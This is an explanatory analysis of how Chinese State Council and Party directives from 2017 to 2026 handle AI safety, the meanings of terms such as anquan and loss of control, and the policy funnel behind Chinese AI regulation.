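# How China's State Council directives treat frontier AI risk

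## Who makes Chinese AI policy, and what its safety terms mean

China's State Council is the national cabinet, headed by the premier. It directs the ministries and provincial governments, and it steers artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through plans and through opinions (*yijian*), policy documents that set goals and tasks for lower levels of government. These plans and opinions are not laws and carry no penalties for companies. In recent years Chinese leaders have also begun to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and catastrophic risk, which means harm on a very large scale, such as AI-aided biological weapons or a lasting loss of human control. How much a statement about safety in a State Council document matters depends on who has to act on it and which of several meanings "safety" has there.

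### The order of authority

The Communist Party outranks the cabinet. Xi Jinping and the Party's Central Committee set priorities, and state bodies decide how to carry them out. Some officials hold posts in both hierarchies. As of mid-2026, Ding Xuexiang sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, and oversees economic planning and the national science agenda as executive vice premier, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, Asia Society's briefing on the planned talks between Washington and Beijing.

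Each ministry is responsible for a different area. The National Development and Reform Commission handles planning and infrastructure, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) industrial policy, the Ministry of Science and Technology research, and the Ministry of Public Security cybercrime and enforcement. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services, is part of the Party bureaucracy but also has an identity within the government. Sheehan (2024) calls it "one organization with two nameplates" in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. A Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, oversees the CAC, whose head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. The State Council is therefore not the only superior of the most important AI regulator.

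Below the regulators come the standards bodies. TC260, the national technical committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards, works under the CAC.

| Document | Usual issuer | Example | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party outline or decision | Central Committee | Outline on a rule-of-law-based society, 2020 | Party and state bodies |
| Law | National People's Congress, the legislature | Cybersecurity Law, 2017 | Companies, citizens and agencies |
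| Plan | State Council | New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | Ministries and provinces |
| Opinions | State Council, at times with the Central Committee | Opinions on science and technology ethics, 2022 | Lower levels of government |
| Departmental regulation | CAC with co-signing ministries | Deep synthesis provisions, 2022 | Companies offering the service |
| Technical standard | TC260 and similar committees | Standards for labelling AI-generated content | Companies, often by way of a regulation |

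Standards can constrain companies more than their formal status suggests. The CAC's algorithm registry began as a filing system for basic facts about companies' algorithms. In 2023, Sheehan reports, regulators began treating it more like a licence, accepting a model only once they were satisfied that it was safe enough. That October, a standards body published a draft setting out the tests a generative model would have to pass before it was accepted. Objectionable material had to make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset, and over 90 percent of the answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable.

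A case from 2021 shows how a State Council statement can influence a company. In September 2020 a magazine described how the algorithms of two food-delivery platforms pushed couriers to run red lights, which caused a public outcry. On 7 July 2021 the State Council issued a statement on platform workers that called on delivery firms to improve those algorithms. Later that month seven agencies told the platforms to set delivery times with a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one. In August the CAC included protections for these workers in its draft regulation on recommendation algorithms. An engineering manager at one platform later told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. The State Council's statement contributed to these changes, but it may not have been the most important cause. Advisers who worked on the regulation said the magazine article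 had prompted it.

### Anquan, controllable, loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety, against accidents, and security, against attack or political threat. Translators into English have to choose one or give both. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) quotes Xi's 2018 call for AI that is "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable", where the translator added the bracketed words. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* uses "safety/security". Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, uses "safe/secure" in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #20*.

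Translating *anquan* as "safety" or "security" can change what a reader thinks a rule is about. One example is *zhuyao anquan fengxian*, "main *anquan* risks", a phrase from standards that the CAC released in March 2025. Readers will expect accidents, such as a system acting against its instructions, if the phrase is translated as "main safety risks", and hackers if it is translated as "main security risks". The list itself has 31 entries and begins with violations of the Party-state's "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes the resulting tests, for which developers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least monthly. One set of sample questions, written with help from a body involved in drafting the standard, treats talk of Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to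 national unity.

China Media Project uses this against Western analysts, including Sheehan, who see Chinese and international ideas of AI safety drawing closer. Its best evidence concerns an AI safety pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024, which the Carnegie researcher Scott Singer had read as a sign of consensus on catastrophic risk. Ten of the seventeen also had input into the CAC's standards. That is good evidence of what companies had to test for in 2025, and it fits the assessment in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* that China's first national AI security standards cover current harms but not emerging frontier risks. It is weaker evidence about what else *anquan* covers, because a company can screen its model for remarks about Taiwan and also test whether it helps with chemical weapons, and Chinese officials would use the word for both.

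"Controllable" (*kekong*) also has several meanings. It names the official aim of keeping AI under human and state direction, but Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The word by itself is therefore weak evidence that an author has runaway AI in mind.

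"Loss of control" (*shikong*) is narrower and refers to an AI system acting outside human direction, whether one misbehaving agent or a system that people can no longer stop. Xi used the term in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, which Arcesati identifies as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. He had raised loss of control that January, but about future technologies in general. She doubts that the speech makes clear what he fears. The day before the speech, a Party theory journal had published an essay that included preserving human judgement and power in the AI age as part of human control, which is broader than what Western safety researchers usually mean.

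### The policy funnel

Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, worked out how Chinese AI rules are made by tracing the terms and clauses of finished regulations back to their origins. He describes the rulemaking process as a funnel with four layers.

Sheehan describes four layers that shape Chinese AI policy. The first is real-world roots: a new technology, business model or social problem that creates the need for a policy and limits regulators' options. The second is the worldview of Xi and the Party, which determines whether the event counts as a problem and of what sort. The third is what Sheehan calls the world of ideas, where scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over remedies. The fourth is the Party and state bureaucracy, where officials draft, negotiate and sign the rules. Ideas move back and forth between the layers,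 and most of the activity on AI has taken place in the last two. Sheehan found no sign that Xi was managing AI rules in detail, but Xi sets the general direction, and nobody drafts a rule that contradicts his stated wishes. The State Council had no part in the AI regulations that Sheehan examined in 2023, though he expected it and the legislature to act as gatekeepers for any national AI law.

The regulation on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, went through all four layers. In February 2019 an internet user known as Face Change Bro posted a clip from a 1994 television series in which he replaced one actress's face with another's. The clip went viral, and within two days he took it down and apologised. Some ministries raised deepfakes with the legislature, which was then revising the civil code. By June the legislature had adopted a ban on using "information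 technology fabrication" to violate a person's rights to their likeness.

The CAC wanted more than this, but it knew little about the technology. In early 2019 it had asked an industry alliance, led in practice by an MIIT think tank, to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The committee held workshops with academics and platform companies, and later collected examples of software for making and detecting deepfakes. But in August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and people began to worry about privacy. In November the CAC and two other agencies issued rules that banned the use of deep learning for "fake news" and required labels on false audio and video. Sheehan considers these rules a slapdash and vaguely scoped response to the outcry.

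Companies then joined the discussion. In May 2020 the research arm of Tencent, the owner of WeChat, published a report that called the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis", a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. Tencent wanted regulators to consider useful products as well as fraud. Regulators adopted the term, but the report may also have broadened the eventual regulation, which, like the report, covered AI-generated text and image enhancement.

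In December 2020 the Central Committee put deepfakes on a long list of internet matters that needed legal rules within five years. Sheehan reads this as a success for the CAC, which had spent three years making itself the obvious regulator for deepfakes and then got them onto the leadership's list. A directive that looks like an order from the top can begin as a regulator's own project, and the same may be true of tasks in State Council documents.

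Drafting took another year. A CAC bureau writes the text with outside help (a single regulation may involve more than a hundred experts) and circulates it to the other CAC bureaus, then to other ministries. It then publishes a draft for comment, revises it and sends it to the ministries again. The CAC issued the deep synthesis draft alone in January 2022. MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security co-signed the final version on 25 November, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers must mark synthetic content with a digital watermark, add a visible label where it could mislead the public, and remind users to get consent before they edit someone's face or voice. Companies that supply the underlying technology must file with the algorithm registry. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the signing, and by April 2023 the CAC had published a draft of another regulation.

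Much of this happened in private, and Sheehan says he does not know how Tencent's term got into the draft. His cases are also all rules about online content, the CAC's traditional area of responsibility. In 2023 he doubted that the CAC could keep its leading role once regulation reached areas such as frontier AI research.

### How frontier risk got in

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace concern about frontier AI to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s and follow it through a handful of well-connected people, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

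In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on a set of AI principles that included safety and controllability. Xue Lan, a policy scholar and outside adviser to the State Council, chaired the expert committee whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI to always remain under human control. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, has been the bluntest. He told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists sign joint warnings about rogue or misused AI.

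Foreign events gave these people an opportunity. In November 2023 China signed the declaration of the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, which said that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. At the same summit, Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes, government bodies for testing such models. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the economic and social agenda for five years, adopted the goal of creating an AI safety supervision system. It did not specify which risks the system should address, and the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai nevertheless began competing to become China's safety institute.

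The outcome was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under MIIT. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China abroad, though it also advised the government to some extent. Several members evaluate models, but the association does not. As of mid-2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than a hundred people. Its website existed only in English. Fu Ying claimed it had government support, but the researchers could not establish which part of the government backed it. The word order in its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development"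 in English and after it in Chinese.

The researchers concluded that Beijing probably backed the association mainly to have a seat in international discussions. They also saw hints that it influenced domestic policy. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official account warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, wording now standard in Chinese policy. The timing and vocabulary are consistent with the advisers having influenced policy, but are weak evidence of it. The researchers suggested treating the World AI Conference that July as an early test. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event, CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, and the organisers released a global action plan with detailed safety proposals whose implementation remained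 unclear.

A year later, the advisers still had less power than their standing suggested. Asia Society found in mid-2026 that no Chinese body had a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risk. Some institutions could test models and others had authority, but none had both. Not all experts considered the risk urgent, either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

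In May 2026, on the podcast transcribed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan argued that Beijing is handling AI as it once handled the internet. It controls the political dangers first, then uses the technology for growth, and only later governs the wider social effects. He dated the control phase to 2021 through 2023 and thought the last phase was just beginning. He said the leaders had put AI safety on the agenda but "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". People involved in drafting TC260's safety framework had told him much the same the previous September. He was describing the period before Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed Washington that spring, and he spoke two months before Xi's speech in Shanghai. He had heard contradictory accounts of how the Chinese bureaucracy reacted to Mythos. Some of his contacts met officials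 who saw it as one more cyber problem, and others met officials who seemed shaken.

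## The 2025 AI Plus opinions and the 2017 plan before them

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) already contains most of the safety vocabulary that Chinese leaders use for AI today. The plan, released on 20 July 2017, called for China to keep pace with the world's leaders in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The motive was largely economic. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) places the plan in a "go-go era", when China's share of global equity investment in AI reached 48 percent and its leaders hoped that state direction would help close the technological gap with the United States.

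### Safety in the 2017 plan

The 2017 plan first mentions safety in a paragraph on the uncertainties of AI. The State Council expected changes in employment, violations of privacy, and difficulties for law and international relations. None of these problems involves an AI system acting outside human direction. The council told officials to develop AI vigorously, but also to strengthen "forward-looking prevention", minimise risk and ensure "safe, reliable, and controllable" development.

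The plan comes closest to that subject in a passage on international cooperation, which commits China to studying shared problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". The translators did not explain "robot alienation". In Marxist writing, alienation is when people's products come to confront them as a hostile power, so the phrase may refer to machines that turn against their makers. It may instead mean something vaguer about robots and society.

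Safety research has a small place in the plan. The plan lists eight basic theories and eight key technologies for researchers to pursue, and safety is on neither list. It appears instead under infrastructure, where the last of five support platforms is meant to produce test models and evaluation tools for the security of AI algorithms. In a later section on supervision, the State Council goes further and calls for systematic testing methods, a test platform that works across fields, and evaluation of each system's risk, uncertainty and interpretability (how well people can understand why it produces its results). The goals for 2025 included "AI security assessment and control capabilities". The goals for 2030 added fuller laws and ethical norms, but no new safety capability.

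The 2017 plan also calls for an early warning mechanism based on AI security monitoring in its section on supervision, and a separate passage on ethics calls for solutions to emergencies in complex AI scenarios. The worries behind these measures were mostly social. The State Council told officials to focus on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. It put the plan's implementation office in the Ministry of Science and Technology.

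After the Third Plenum of July 2024, official study materials co-edited by Xi again stressed forward-looking prevention and minimising risk, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The materials also grouped AI safety with biological security, cybersecurity and natural disasters.

### The emergency plan and the April 2025 formula

AI entered China's national emergency planning in February 2025, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued a new emergency response plan to replace the one from 2005. Xinhua, the state news agency, released the main contents on 25 February. The Chinese text, *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, mentions AI once, with "AI safety" as the last named item on a long list of things for local governments and departments to monitor, after earthquakes, infectious diseases, food and drug safety, financial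 anomalies and network data security.

The plan's definition of an emergency covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social order, but does not mention AI. It counts cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents as accidents, and the CAC coordinates the response to them. The CAC might handle an AI incident that falls into one of those categories, but the plan does not assign AI incidents as such to anyone.

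Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take the mention of AI in the plan's list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risk, meaning events that could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. The list is weak evidence for that, since it also includes traffic conditions and plant pests. Slightly stronger support comes from a general rule elsewhere in the plan that officials must escalate decisively when they face improbable, high-risk and extreme events. The rule would apply to an AI catastrophe, but the drafters wrote it for emergencies of every kind. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) concludes more cautiously that AI had become part of emergency planning but that detailed measures for frontier AI had yet to appear.

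Xi mentioned monitoring, warning and emergency response together in one sentence on 25 April, at the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018, according to state media (Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025). Xinhua's summary has one paragraph on risk, and most of the rest is about research, chips, data, industry and talent. It uses *kekong* ("controllable") in two senses. Xi wanted AI to be controllable, and he also wanted an "autonomously controllable" system of chips and basic software, to make China technologically self-reliant.

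Concordia AI considered the formula one of the most specific descriptions of AI safety mechanisms yet in a high-level Chinese document. It also found that the government had never before applied the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" to AI. But the summary does not mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence, and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialized in computer vision and had rarely discussed large models in public. Xinhua did not report what he told the Politburo. According to Concordia AI, he warned three months later at the World AI Conference of losing control through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable versions of themselves.

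It is unclear who came up with the formula. ChinaTalk noticed a resemblance to documents that China's new safety association, CnAISDA, had circulated in Paris that February. A more ordinary possible source is China's Emergency Response Law, which Zhang and colleagues describe as dividing emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and rebuilding. The February plan has almost the same sequence of headings, and Xi's formula matches the middle two phases. He may have been extending to AI the procedure that China already uses for floods and epidemics. If so, the formula is evidence that leaders want to be ready for AI incidents, but it doesn't show which incidents they expect.

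### What the AI Plus opinions ask for

Four months later the State Council sent the formula to every province and ministry in Document No. 11, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), commonly called the AI Plus opinions. It completed the document on 21 August and released it on 26 August. The name recalls "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy that included AI only as its eleventh sub-item, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* points out.

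The opinions are a programme for getting people, companies and government offices to use AI. They cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The adoption rate of new smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". Geopolitechs takes the first target to mean 70 percent of people in China, but the State Council did not specify whether it was counting people, households or firms. It also combined agents with connected cars, phones, home appliances and other devices, so a province could report high adoption with few agents in use.

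The agents matter most for loss of control, because they take actions as well as answer questions. The State Council wants them in finance, law, transport and logistics, and in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. It also wants AI to help with policing, disaster prevention and command decisions. Much of the opinions' content on *anquan* is likewise about using AI to protect the public or the state.

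Risks from AI itself come mainly at the end, in items 13 and 14, the last two before the instructions on implementation.

| Item | Task for officials | What the text leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | Improve evaluation and risk management of state investment in AI | Nothing about safety; the risk is to capital |
| 13 | Increase public funding, long-term capital and procurement | Whether funding depends on safety work |
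| 13 | Refine laws and ethics codes, and advance legislation for AI's "healthy development" | Which laws, and when |
| 13 | "Optimize" security assessment and filing | Whether this means stricter checks or faster ones |
| 14 | Build security capabilities for algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications | Who builds them, and to what standard |
| 14 | Prevent risks from black-box effects, hallucinations and algorithmic bias | How serious the harms could be |
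| 14 | Strengthen forward-looking assessment, monitoring and handling | What assessors should look for |
| 14 | Make AI applications compliant, transparent and trustworthy | How to judge this |
| 14 | Establish monitoring, warning and emergency response systems | Who runs them, and what triggers a response |
| 14 | Combine government guidance with industry self-discipline, and manage AI by category and grade | The categories and grades |

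The clause on legislation uses nearly the same words as the State Council's 2025 legislative plan, issued in May. Concordia AI found that neither that plan nor the legislature's own gave priority to a comprehensive AI law. The filing clause also refers to an existing system. Under CAC measures of August 2023, providers whose generative AI services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. According to Zhang and colleagues, providers must show, among other things, that they uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, respect individual rights and are adequately transparent and reliable. Administering this system better would not by itself add a test for dangerous capabilities.

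The three model risks in item 14 are black-box models, whose reasoning people cannot inspect; hallucinations, which are confident falsehoods; and algorithmic bias, which is unfair treatment of some groups. Only the first has much bearing on loss of control, since a developer who cannot see why a model acts will struggle to tell whether it is following instructions. The State Council did not make that connection. Its goal was to make applications compliant, transparent and trustworthy, which is a goal for products in use.

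The full phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" appears in the section on international cooperation. There the State Council calls for countries to "jointly assess and actively respond to AI application risks", with the United Nations as the main channel for global governance. "Application risks" is a narrow term that fits a hospital's misuse of a diagnostic tool better than a model's resistance to shutdown during testing, before anyone has put the model to use.

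### What the opinions leave out

The AI Plus opinions do not mention loss of control or the use of AI to make weapons. They also set no capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Item 7 calls for better systems for assessing models, but the stated purpose is to make the models more capable.

The drafters could have known about thresholds from work within China. In July 2025, a month before the opinions came out, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Zhang and colleagues describe its "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and its "red lines", which can lead to limits on a model's development or release.

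The opinions also do not ask any ministry to impose duties on frontier developers. Opinions cannot bind companies directly, but the State Council could have told the CAC or another ministry to draft such duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is an example. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

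The State Council gave overall coordination to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and did not name the CAC or any other safety regulator. The science ministry had led in 2017, so the change of coordinator fits a shift from research to deployment. Concordia AI noted that the NDRC's annual report in March 2025 referred for the first time to integrating safety and ethics into AI research and applications. But the NDRC's main business is still economic planning, and the opinions give it numerical targets for adoption and none for safety.

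The AI Plus opinions also promote open-source release without discussing its risks. In item 11, the State Council supports open-source communities, wants universities to count contributions towards course credit and staff evaluations, and hopes for projects with international influence. Open release lets outsiders study and adapt a model, but they can also strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model once others have downloaded it. According to Zhang and colleagues, TC260's AI safety framework does acknowledge that people could misuse open-source models.

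### Low priority, or work for other bodies

One explanation for these omissions is that the State Council considers frontier risk unimportant compared with adoption. Another is that it left specific risks to the bodies that write standards and regulations.

Good evidence shows that other bodies were working on the subject. Concordia AI reported that in January 2025 TC260 circulated a draft map of 24 current and future standards, with plans for standards on loss of control, alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and agent safety. It also reported that in March a committee under the industry ministry, MIIT, planned standards on interpretability and risk classification within two to three years. Weeks after the AI Plus opinions, TC260 released the second version of its safety framework, which Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts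 and policy advisers understand AI risks. The framework's loss-of-control scenarios are far more specific than anything in the opinions.

A broad document also has reason to avoid detail. The 2026 Five-Year Plan repeats the monitoring, warning and response formula and again names few risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) considers general mechanisms sensible in a text that must stay relevant for five years. The same argument applies to the AI Plus opinions, whose goals run to 2035.

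But the opinions are specific in places. They mention brain-computer interfaces, smart homes and university course credits, and they name some specific risks, though not the most severe ones. The 2017 plan was also a long-range development document, with goals to 2030, yet it mentioned robot alienation and gave more detail on safety testing. The timing also weakens the delegation argument. TC260 published the first version of its framework in September 2024, almost a year before the opinions, and that version already covered weapons and loss of human control. The State Council may have seen no need to repeat it, but the committee's work cannot have been a response to the opinions.

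The lower bodies' next measures are a better test of the State Council's intent. If it had meant these bodies to turn its general language into controls on frontier AI, some binding requirement should have followed. In September 2025 TC260 issued emergency response guidelines for generative AI, with ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and procedures for each phase of an emergency. The guidelines put the general language into practice, yet Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found only brief references to frontier risks in them. In October the legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law without creating any new legal requirements.

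Delegation therefore explains why the opinions lack technical detail, but the low priority given to frontier risk better explains why they do not order anyone to regulate frontier developers. The priority is only relatively low, since the State Council did include monitoring and emergency response in a document about adoption. A state-affiliated think tank also ranked loss of control low in the report Concordia AI described. Zhang and colleagues, who are more optimistic about official intentions, still found that Chinese rules mainly targeted content and security harms. They recommended that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain safety policies, neither of which was in Document No. 11.

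## The 2026 Five-Year Plan, cabinet meetings and the AI law

In 2026 China's leaders repeatedly addressed AI safety, in documents for the legislature, cabinet meetings, a speech by Xi and a joint directive of the Party and the State Council. The wording changed from one text to the next, and some of the changes bear on whether frontier developers will face new duties.

### The March documents

Premier Li Qiang presented the Government Work Report to the legislature on 5 March. This annual report reviews the past year and sets priorities for the next. According to Concordia AI, it was the first work report to call for "improving AI governance". The phrase, eight characters in Chinese, does not specify what needs improving. Most of the other AI content was about growth, including faster adoption of agents and support for open-source communities. The draft Li presented ranked Chinese research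 and use of AI among the most advanced in the world.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, goes into more detail. The State Council drafts five-year plans and the legislature approves them, so they carry more authority than opinions such as AI Plus. The legislature passed this one on 12 March and published it the next day, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The 14th Plan had only a brief line about accelerating innovation in AI safety technology, whereas the new plan also makes officials responsible for administering safety.

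The main passage is in chapter 14 of the official Chinese text, the NPC Standing Committee's *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026). Officials are to improve algorithm filing, transparency management and security assessment, and to explore rules for dividing responsibility among developers, operators and users. They are also to "promote the establishment" of risk management across the full life cycle of AI, and to improve a system of safety monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The description of that system repeats Xi's wording from April 2025, with "safety monitoring" in place of "technology monitoring".

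"Life cycle" could be the most important of these terms. The CAC's existing filing and assessment rules apply to services that companies offer to the public. Life-cycle management could also cover training and a developer's internal use of a model, which is when the developer might first find that it cannot control the model. But the plan does not list the stages the term covers, and "promote the establishment" is weak wording for a Chinese plan.

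In one sentence, the plan calls for a crackdown on data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, the only AI-related abuses it names. All three involve people misusing technology, not an AI system acting against instructions. The plan gives more attention to employment, which Concordia AI found in several sections, with calls to monitor AI's effect on the labour market, retrain workers and help people keep their jobs.

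In chapter 12 of the 15th Five-Year Plan, the State Council wants researchers to explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Concordia AI is more cautious, noting that the Politburo briefly used the term in 2023, that the Chinese term need not carry the connotations of the English one, and that "exploring" paths implies no near-term timetable.

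The plan attaches no safety condition to this goal, which comes at the end of a sentence encouraging work on agents, robots and groups of cooperating AI systems. Soon afterwards, the plan calls for a system to evaluate what models can do. Such a system might reveal dangerous abilities, but the section is about making models better, and the plan does not connect the evaluations to the risk management in chapter 14. A government that saw AGI as a likely source of loss of control would have had good reason to connect them.

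Safety research has a small place in the new plan, as it did in the 2017 one. Euclera's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, lists interpretability among the AI research priorities, along with chips, software and "AI data governance and security". That may fund work that safety researchers value. But companies also want to understand their models for commercial reasons, so the priority need not reflect concern about loss of control.

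Some people at the March meetings used blunter language than the plan's. Concordia AI reports that Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" capabilities could escape human control. He also recommended using AI for cyber defence, which is his company's business. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed a multi-ministry emergency mechanism for AI, with regular drills. Li Lecheng, the industry minister at the time, said that AI must remain under people's control. In its own report, the NDRC promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks, a slightly more specific commitment than in the previous year's report.

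### The June meeting

On 29 June Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council executive meeting, a regular session where senior officials settle current business. According to Xinhua's Chinese account, the meeting called for holding the "safety bottom line" on AI and for better rules on science and technology ethics, testing and certification. It also called for a supervision system that adapts over time and treats AI differently by category and grade. "Bottom line" is a common official phrase for a limit that must not be crossed, but the State Council did not explain where this limit lies.

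Xinhua's English version, *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), mentions the "bottom line of AI security" and international cooperation but omits testing, certification and graded supervision, which were the only new regulatory tools in the announcement.

Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, concluded from the Chinese text that "Beijing is getting ready to gate model releases" (*State Council signals AI safety testing regime*, 2026), meaning that developers would need approval before releasing a model. This is a reasonable guess because certification normally involves someone checking a product against a standard, and grading AI systems has little point unless the higher grades face stricter requirements.

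However, the official text has too little detail to confirm this. It does not mention model releases, name a testing body or specify whether certification would be compulsory. The wording would also fit a voluntary quality mark. At the same meeting, the State Council called for ultra-large computing clusters and faster commercial use of AI, and the two government researchers Xinhua quoted discussed markets and growth.

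China already requires public generative AI services to pass tests and register with the CAC, though the tests mostly cover content. A new scheme would matter for frontier risk if it tested for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, or if it applied before a company began using a model internally. Nothing in the June text suggests that it would do either.

In April, MIIT and nine other bodies issued measures on AI ethics review that come closer to controlling which research can go ahead. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed. A developer's own committee can carry out this first review, but certain high-risk projects also need expert review. The draft had required committees only "where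 conditions permit", and the ministries removed that qualification. How much the measures constrain a frontier developer will depend on supporting standards for risk assessment and review procedures, which two state-affiliated institutes were still planning to write in the spring.

### Xi's speech and the October texts

Xi went further on 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In passages that a Xinhua commentary quoted two days later, he said that AI should be a "trusted tool" for humanity and that people must ensure it always stays under human control. He argued that as the technology advances, governments need to regulate more precisely and improve measures against loss of control in good time. He also repeated the monitoring, warning and response formula, but put laws and regulations first.

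The expert committee under Xue Lan had already put nearly the same requirement for human control into its ethical norms in 2021. Xi gave the idea much more authority by using it, whether or not he took it from the committee.

Xinhua's commentary suggests how official writers understood Xi. It lists algorithmic bias, "information cocoons" (feeds that narrow what people see) and data abuse, and warns against AI going out of control and harming human welfare, but doesn't describe how that might happen. Xi was also speaking to foreign governments, and in the same speech he criticised countries that put their own security above that of others.

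The ministries took up parts of the speech. On 31 July Jiang Yi, the NDRC's spokesman, repeated Xi's image of AI as a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, TMTPost reported. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that he also said people should lead AI's development, but the specific effects he wanted to manage were on the economy, employment and income distribution. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His ministry handles counter-espionage and political security, so he probably means something different by *anquan* than a researcher who studies runaway AI would.

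On 9 October, the Central Committee and the State Council had an early opportunity to adopt Xi's language when they issued joint opinions on "new quality productive forces", his term for growth driven by advanced technology. The passage on AI, as quoted by National Business Daily, is almost entirely about applications. Its last sentence calls for systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. The passage does not mention laws or loss of control.

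A week later, on 16 October, a State Council executive meeting heard a report on the progress of AI Plus. The meeting asked officials to tailor their measures to each industry, by category and grade, to strengthen risk assessment and to hold the safety bottom line.

| Date in 2026 | Text | Main wording on safety | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 March | Government Work Report | Improve AI governance | First such call in a work report |
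| 12 March | 15th Five-Year Plan | Life-cycle risk management; safety monitoring, risk warning, emergency response | Adds the life cycle to the 2025 formula |
| 29 June | State Council meeting | Safety bottom line; rules for ethics, testing and certification; adaptive, graded supervision | Adds testing and certification; drops the formula and the life cycle |
| 17 July | Xi's speech, as quoted by Xinhua | AI always under human control; measures against loss of control; laws, technology monitoring, risk warning, emergency response | Adds human control and loss of control; restores the formula, with laws; no testing or certification |
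| 9 October | Joint opinions, passage on AI | Technology monitoring, risk warning, emergency response; safe, reliable and controllable | Drops laws and loss of control |
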